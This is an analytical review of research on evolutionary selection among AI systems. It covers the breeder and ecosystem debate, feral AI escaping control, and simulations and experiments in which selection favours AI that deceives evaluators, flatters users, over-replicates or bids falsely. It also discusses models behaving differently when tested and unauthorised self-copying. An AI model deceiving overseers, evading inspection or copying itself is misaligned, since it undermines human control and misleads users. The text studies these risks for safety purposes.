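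In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws on Drexler to argue that language models cannot be deceptive in the way animals are. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings is unaware of them, but its genes spread because the patterns fool predators. But the future spread of a deployed language model, he says, does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This goes too far. OpenAI restored GPT-4o because many users were attached to it, so at least one model has stayed in service partly because of how it treated people. Developers also learn from such episodes which qualities customers will pay for. A model can stay in service this way without wanting to survive, just as the moth's genes persist without wanting to. Drexler is more cautious than Boudry. He claims only that self-preserving systems are not the default, and grants that some conditions, including economic pressure on AI companies,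 could produce them.

Drexler worries that selection will make AI very good at pleasing people, and that this could be catastrophic. Social media algorithms already hold people's attention, roughly as companies selected them to do, and some users have become addicted or more extreme as a result. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly finds no reason for AI to seek domination but predicts that it will be sycophantic. It cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions, and some of those people killed themselves.

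In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also attribute the danger to something other than selfishness, but they still consider AI evolution a threat. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists them with Hendrycks among those who warn that AI evolution could become uncontrolled.

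AI can be dangerous without being selfish. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation, selecting AI agents for cheap answers also made the answers much less accurate, although no agent was pursuing its own interests. The agents inherited instructions that suited the market. Hendrycks's conclusion may therefore hold even without his third premise. Competition could select for AI that harms people because it is addictive, careless or indifferent to outsiders, and critics who show only that AI will not be selfish have not ruled this out.

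### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), warning about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open competition that nobody controls. The distinction resembles Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AI.

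Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving towards systems that evolve as wild organisms do, though they don't claim that AI has reached that point. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it on programming tasks. Over time the programs also get better at rewriting programs. Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people still choose the tests that determine which programs have successors, which makes the system a highly automated breeder scenario.

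Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding is a reassuring precedent. Breeders selected animals for the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, and plants for the size of their stalks, none of which affected whether people could control them. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, and people's greater intelligence is largely why they can control other species.

The history of breeding supports Boudry a little more than this suggests, because breeders often did select for controllability. Belyaev, for example, selected foxes for tameness and produced tame foxes. Boudry's own counterexample is weaker. He notes that chess programs have played far better than any human for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, and nothing it has learned would help it mislead its owner. General-purpose AI learns about people, computers and its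 own testing, and this knowledge could make it harder to control if it ever had a reason to resist. Boudry is right that greater intelligence need not give an AI that reason, but if something else does, greater intelligence makes the consequences worse, as Müller and colleagues argue.

### Who is the breeder?

It isn't obvious who the breeder would be in a breeder scenario. Anyone can download, copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and colleagues think that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors making choices, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for the version that keeps people online longest, and criminals may select for skill at hacking.

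Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Nobody planned the crops or dogs of medieval Europe, which came from the choices of thousands of farmers and owners. Such varied preferences should also make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as dogs diverged into very different breeds. He adds that criminals and the people who run platforms are still choosing traits they value. Cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted them to be, not because of a blind process.

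This reply is convincing about who deserves the blame, but less convincing about control. Each choice may reflect what somebody wants even if nobody chose the overall result. The medieval dog owners had different tastes, but almost all of them wanted a dog that didn't bite its owner, and that shared preference made dogs as a whole safer to keep. AI users also share a preference for AI that is useful, cheap and harmless to themselves. Fewer of them care whether it harms strangers, and most cannot check.

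Customers therefore select mainly for what they notice. If people slightly prefer assistants that agree with them, flattery can spread through the whole population of models even though no customer asked for it. Each developer that refuses to supply it will lose some business. Companies also select, by copying whatever seems to have made a competitor succeed. Like Alchian's firms, they may copy the wrong features along with the right ones.

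AI systems have begun to influence which models are selected too. Drexler notes that they increasingly help to design new models, write training data and evaluate the results. If the AI that grades candidate models slightly favours answers that resemble its own, each new model will inherit a little more of the grader's character, although no person selected for it. Hendrycks warns that people will have less influence over each new generation if AI runs its development.

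Boudry defines domestication by control over reproduction. By that definition, AI might cease to be domesticated even if people still owned every computer and approved every release, because AI systems could be making nearly all the decisions that determined which traits survived. This problem did not arise with dogs and cattle, because breeders did not let the animals decide which of them would reproduce.

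### Could people contain feral AI?

The other route to an ecosystem scenario is escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it could allow evolution to begin.

Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, and that it would be hard to eradicate. He and his opponents agree that the main reason is that any imperfect attempt at control selects for whatever can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

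Suppose that 10,000 copies of a program are spreading uncontrolled on the internet. Each makes one new copy a day, and defenders then delete 60% of all the copies, so the number falls by a fifth every day. But one of the original 10,000 is a variant that is harder to find. Defenders delete only 40% of its descendants each day, so their number grows by a fifth every day. The total falls to about 125 after 23 days, which looks like success. By day 51 it is above 10,000 again, and almost all the copies are descendants of the variant.

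*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that control must therefore be "absolute and complete". The example suggests that slightly less control would be enough. Every variant would die out if defenders could delete more than half of its copies each day, provided that no better variant arose first. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody, but smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

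Feral AI might also be less hostile at first than a wild animal. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that wolves are wild, whereas feral dogs descend from tame ones and still wag their tails. Similarly, an escaped AI would start with the docility its developers gave it. How long it stayed docile would depend on whether docility helped or hindered its spread. Dogs take a year or more to produce a generation, while a program may take minutes, so feral dogs are weak evidence of how quickly an AI could lose its docility.

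Boudry expects a long arms race with no final winner. Computer viruses have evaded antivirus software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Domesticated AI could track down feral AI. He thinks feral AI could win permanently only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

The comparison with parasites is shaky, however. Many parasites spare their hosts because they would die without them. Feral AI would have a similar reason to spare people while it relied on them to maintain its computers and power stations, but not necessarily afterwards. The HUN-REN summary treats feral AI more as a competitor that would eventually divert resources people need. Competitors sometimes drive others to extinction, and Boudry admits that humans did this to several large animals. He replies that those animals had no intelligent allies,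 whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. The safety of domesticated AI would then matter even more, because people would rely on it to contain feral AI. AI could also cause harm before it became highly intelligent. The rabies virus is extremely simple, yet it manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

### Rare failures

Müller and colleagues give another reason in their reply why breeding could go wrong even without an escape. As AI systems become more complex, nobody will understand their inner workings, so people will have to judge them by their behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

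Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task in 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, the developer would need about 300,000 tests. Those tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it suspected it was being tested.

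Boudry replies that breeders always worked like this. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes, and only recently could anyone alter an animal's DNA directly. This is true, but a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, while a developer who misjudges a model may have a million copies with the same flaw at work before the first failure. Unlike the breeder, the developer can correct or withdraw many of those copies at once, but this only helps if people survive the failure and the developer still controls the copies.

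They also disagree about how to act under such uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They infer that policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. In 2021 several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

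In practice, Müller and colleagues and Boudry agree on one important measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but they differ over how much else to restrict. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control. Taken literally, this would prevent developers from publishing open-weight models, since anyone can copy those. Boudry argues that having many independent breeders is normal and even useful, which counts against central control.

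### When does an AI system become a lineage?

Any of these rules would require regulators to recognise when an AI system has begun to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until somebody turns it into something measurable. They propose that regulators examine five properties:

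- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without human help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls
- whether the system has access to the outside world, through browsers, cloud computers or robots, for example

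The middle three properties correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions, and many ordinary AI products would already have them. A customer-service agent that rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version customers rate highest has heredity, variation and selection. It remains domesticated as long as it cannot start new copies of itself and somebody can shut it down. Copying and outside access are the properties that most clearly separate a product from a potential pest.

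Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and merged models. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require every variant to carry a signature that its developer can revoke. Developers would also have to specify shutdown tests in advance, and their systems would have to pass them under unfamiliar conditions.

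These are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh give no numbers. Epidemiology may offer a useful measure. Public health officials track how many people each infected person infects, because an outbreak grows if the average is above one and shrinks if it is below. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of new copies that each copy of a system makes without human approval. Developers could estimate this in isolated test networks, though a result below one would not guarantee the same on the open internet, where defences vary and the program might change.

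Ancestry records would also help when there are many breeders, because someone would be accountable for each registered variant. But a criminal who modifies a downloaded model has no reason to register it, and revoking a signature stops a program only on computers that check signatures.

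## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems

Most of the dispute over domesticated and feral AI relies on comparisons with dogs, bacteria and companies. A few researchers have instead built mathematical models of selection among AI systems or run small experiments on it. This lets them remove one of the designer's means of control and see what changes.

### When AI systems design their successors

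Harris models AI systems that write their own successors. Each program proposes new programs, which propose others in turn, so the possible designs form a branching tree that never returns to an earlier point. A single step may replace the whole design, whereas biological mutations are mostly small. People can't choose which variations a program proposes. They control only the target of selection, by deciding how much computing power the program's proposals receive, and that amount is the program's fitness.

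A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success, because its descendants may be much fitter or less fit. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit of computing power, A's line has 3 units after one generation and stays there. B's line has 1 unit after one generation, 2 after two and 4 after three, when it overtakes A's.

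Harris measures this long-run success by the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the computing power held by a program's line after t generations, then

lineage exponent = the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows.

A line's exponent is its average growth factor per generation over the very long run, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Each redesign therefore either preserves the founding program's long-run potential or loses some of it, and the lines that lose some eventually shrink to a negligible share.

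None of this guarantees that fitness will rise. If every program proposes a single successor slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to fund, and mean fitness can fall to zero. Harris admits that an intelligent program would be unlikely to do this for no reason, but a temporarily worse design might be a necessary step towards a better one.

Fitness does reach its maximum under a condition that Harris calls locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest value that any line can reach or approach. For example, if η is 10% and a program has a fitness of 2 but its redesigned successors all have a fitness of 1, one unit of the program produces 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units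 of redesigns. The locked copies double every generation while the redesigns stay at 1.8 units, so after ten more generations they hold 99% of the computing power.

Locking, much like a developer's saved copies, prevents a bad redesign from destroying what came before it. A weaker condition, that each program has probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, puts a lower bound on long-run growth, but mean fitness may still rise and fall forever.

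Rising fitness helps people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two independent parts, real ability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, a program reaches the highest possible fitness, 13, only by being as able and as deceptive as possible. With locking, the population ends up at 13, while an equally able but honest program scores 10 and dies out. This result assumes that deception has no drawbacks for the program. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, or if evaluators cut off every program they caught, the winning program might be much more honest.

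Harris tentatively suggests using objective tests to decide which programs reproduce, so that programs gain nothing by deceiving human judges. Programs could still gain by cheating on the tests, as a model did when Anthropic trained it on exploitable environments. High average fitness is also not very reassuring if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. Harris leaves out programs that communicate, react to what people do or combine their code, although real developers constantly borrow from one another.

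### Selection by alignment tests

Better inspection is an obvious remedy for deception. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates a population of models, each with a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value to the world and a signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test. Models with better test scores are more likely to have successors. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good and does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. If value and signal follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

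1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is 25% when the test gives no information about value (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect.

Selecting on the uninformative test raised the deceptive share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that looked bad whether or not they did harm. Giving test scores more weight in reproduction mostly made the population settle sooner and hardly changed the final result, so the quality of the test mattered far more than how strictly it was applied.

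In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, the deceptive cluster made up 10% of beliefs at the start, and 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Part of this increase may come from how Eicher counts deceptive beliefs. The neutral cluster's average value is only slightly above zero, so some of its beliefs probably met the definition of deceptive from the start.

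Eicher then tried several remedies. Evaluators who gradually became better at recognising true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, which a company selling the models might not accept. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the models' average true value. Combining both remedies with random mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulated models also never respond to a test by working out what the evaluator wants.

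### Can prices keep machines useful?

In a market, buyers do some of the inspecting, because they pay less for machines they distrust. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether this is enough. In their model, machines turn electricity into output, and each machine's software divides that output between consumer goods and new machines that run the same software. An efficient machine replaces itself once and puts the rest of its output into consumer goods. Occasionally, a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more copies of itself. People cannot edit the software, but they control the electricity and can cut off power to any machine they recognise as a problem.

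If buyers can see exactly what every machine's software does, prices can solve the problem. Machines that copy themselves too much become worthless, so firms give them less electricity and they stop spreading. The economy stays efficient, as the first welfare theorem would suggest. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine receives the same electricity, and those that make extra copies take over. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people have nothing to consume. Each machine then has just enough electricity to make one copy, so no variant can spread faster.

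Ely and Szentes's main result is that slightly imperfect inspection leads to the same outcome as none. Suppose buyers observe how many copies a machine makes, but with some error. Let n be the number of copies a faulty machine makes and q the chance that its reading is abnormal. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever this happens, the faulty type grows each generation by a factor of

n × (1 − q).

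Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, with the probability of an error falling steadily to zero at that limit. Buyers catch a machine that makes 1.05 copies 12.5% of the time, so its type shrinks by 8% per generation. But they catch a machine that makes 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time, so its type grows by 0.5%. Very small faults spread because, as a fault gets smaller, the chance of detection falls faster than the number of extra copies.

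The economy could take a very long time to reach the outcome the theorem describes. In this example the faulty type needs 140 generations to double. If readings were ten times as precise, even the fastest-spreading fault would need about 14,000 generations. People would probably replace the whole design before then, although Ely and Szentes do not allow for that. The result also depends on errors becoming gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5% of the time, often enough for it to die out.

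### When helping people pays

AI systems might also benefit people because they need people's help. Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for this reason, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine when he would be right. In their model, AI copies belong to lineages that share parameters and infrastructure, so one failure can disable every copy in a lineage. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people or devotes all of them to replication. A failure occurs with probability p, after which people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s.

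Making people better off does not by itself give a lineage any advantage, because a richer society can support more AI of every kind, including lineages that never helped. Selection favours helpfulness only if people direct their support to the copies that helped. Helping then works like insurance, since a lineage gives up some growth in ordinary times and is more likely to survive a failure. If people offer only restoration, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

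p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + R)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. R is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is larger when people restore selfish copies by mistake and when AI can manage without them.

With a 2% chance of failure, a cost of 10%, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the helpful share is 20%. The share falls to about 15% at 95% targeting accuracy, and to zero below about 86%. Even perfect targeting fails once the lineage's ability to restore itself reaches a fifth of people's.

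People can do much better by rewarding helpful copies in ordinary times too. If the reward is a fraction B of what a copy normally earns, selection favours constant helpfulness when (2s − 1) × B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of targeting and c is the cost of helping. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. At 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough. AI companies already depend on rewards like this, since customers pay for useful work. These rewards do less to protect strangers.

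Lo and Zhao argue that these incentives could disappear. Providing its own backups may take a lineage fewer resources than earning human help, or so many copies may compete for that help that each receives very little. People may also stop checking which systems deserve support, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

AI systems may remain somewhat helpful, but not enough for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. AI that cannot restore itself has a built-in limit, because it collapses if there are too few people to repair it. This limit disappears if AI can restore itself. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of self-restoring AI from one starting point. Within ten human generations, helpfulness passed the level that people needed in 52% of the runs. The runs differed only in when failures happened to occur.

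Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values for AI that could not restore itself. Only 2.4% produced enough helpfulness when people offered restoration alone, but 36.4% did when people added a reward of 20%. These figures are not probabilities of survival, since the ranges were chosen for illustration, but the large difference suggests that ordinary rewards matter more than rescue after rare disasters.

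People could instead restrict replication as a penalty for systems they judge to be selfish. Suppose they misjudge 10% of copies. Helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping oversight reduces it by 20%. With a penalty of 30%, helpful copies do best, keeping 87% of their possible growth compared with 85% for pretenders and 73% for openly selfish copies. With a penalty of 90%, helpful copies keep only 82%, because people penalise some of them by mistake, while pretenders still keep 85%. Helpful copies do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If people misjudged only 1% of copies, helpful copies would do best even under the harshest penalty.

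The effects of control may also fade when it ends. If people then support all systems equally, and helpful systems leave 5% fewer descendants than selfish ones in each AI generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls by 5% per generation. With 50 AI generations in a human generation, the ratio would fall to about a thirteenth of its initial value within one human generation.

Both economic models mainly test inspection, but they lead to different conclusions about how accurate it has to be. Lo and Zhao find that inspection with about 86% accuracy can sustain some helpfulness, whereas Ely and Szentes find that even near-perfect inspection eventually fails. The main reason is that Lo and Zhao's copies either help or don't, and people recognise the difference equally well every time. Ely and Szentes's machines can misbehave by any amount, and smaller faults are harder to detect.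 Their assumption seems more realistic, since an assistant that flatters its users slightly is harder to spot than one that lies outright. But Ely and Szentes give people few ways to respond, whereas real developers can retrain or withdraw a model.

### An arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection on actual language models. In each run, 20 agents spent 25 rounds solving arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. There were two markets. One fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one) they wrote.

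Agents that went bankrupt disappeared. For each replacement, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its instructions "with variation". They told neither the agents nor the rewriter how payment worked, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so none of them could plan to exploit the market. In a neutral condition without money, two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round, which showed where rewriting alone would lead. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

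| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The fall in accuracy where tokens cost money is a correlated response of the kind the breeder's equation predicts. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 among the 1,751 agents. By the end, typical instructions in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market were to work step by step.

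Selection was severe. At the start, the average agent in both markets lost more than 200 units per round, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. In the last round, the average token-market agent still wrote 160 tokens and so lost 60 units, which suggests that the population had not finished adapting.

The rise to 94% is harder to interpret because the figure also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. That increase was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it may be real, because Claude seems to make instructions more detailed when it rewrites them. If so, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against this drift.

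The experiment tests control of the target, and it shows how a designer can get exactly what a price rewards while losing something the price doesn't cover. But Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model, and their agents did not trade or communicate. Their market was also unusual because it paid for any answer, whereas a customer who needed correct sums would stop paying long before accuracy fell to 10%. The result is more relevant to work that nobody checks, such as a summary of a document that the customer will never read. A designer could also have noticed the problem in this experiment by reading the agents' instructions, but problems are much harder to notice when selection changes a model's parameters.

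### Training models to win audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the parameters of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training them to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of the message, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the trained models' messages for false or harmful content.

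These are some results from the second method. The first column of figures shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%.

| Model and task | Advantage in win rate (points) | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
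| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The one decrease was in false information in Llama's social media posts. Most changes were small in absolute terms but would add up for a company that sends many messages. Qwen's increase on social media would mean about 31,000 more false posts per million.

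The study's summary pairs its best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in win rate raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The sales figure also measures the preferences of simulated people rather than purchases. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so at least that model's gain was not limited to the simulated audience.

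It is less clear that false claims won over the audience. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by two-fifths while its win rate hardly changed, and Llama became more popular on social media while posting less false information. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so they can't separate the effect of pursuing approval from the effect of further training in general. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would serve as a control, as Pilgrim's neutral condition did.

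Like Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou tested the selection target. They found that audience approval was a poor proxy for honest persuasion, and that instructing the models to be truthful did not make up for it.

### Agents that revise their own strategy

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a designer's influence over variation. They had six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. GPT-4o played the client, who chose a winner after seeing only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who knew the truth but could not affect the choice. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. Depending on the condition, the researchers encouraged it to be honest, encouraged it to mislead or gave it no guidance.

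When Qwen3-Max was allowed to deceive, it won 12% of contracts before revising its strategy and 56% afterwards. Its work had not improved, but its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues report that agents also drifted towards deception when they revised their strategies without guidance. They add that deceptive strategies carried over well to new kinds of contract, while honest ones often failed outside the situation they were developed in. If this holds more widely, encouraging honest revisions may not be enough when customers choose whoever makes the best promises.

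Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace, but their experiment does not establish this. Before any agent revised its instructions, and even when nobody mentioned deception, the auditor already found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and no population of agents competed over generations. A test of stability would have to introduce a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and see whether the honest ones spread.

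That test's result would probably depend on what the client could learn. In these scenarios the client never finds out whether the winner can do the job, so a false promise carries no penalty. Real clients often find out, and can then refuse to hire the same firm again or sue it. Giving the client even part of the auditor's findings before it chooses would show how much inspection is needed to make honest bidding the better strategy.
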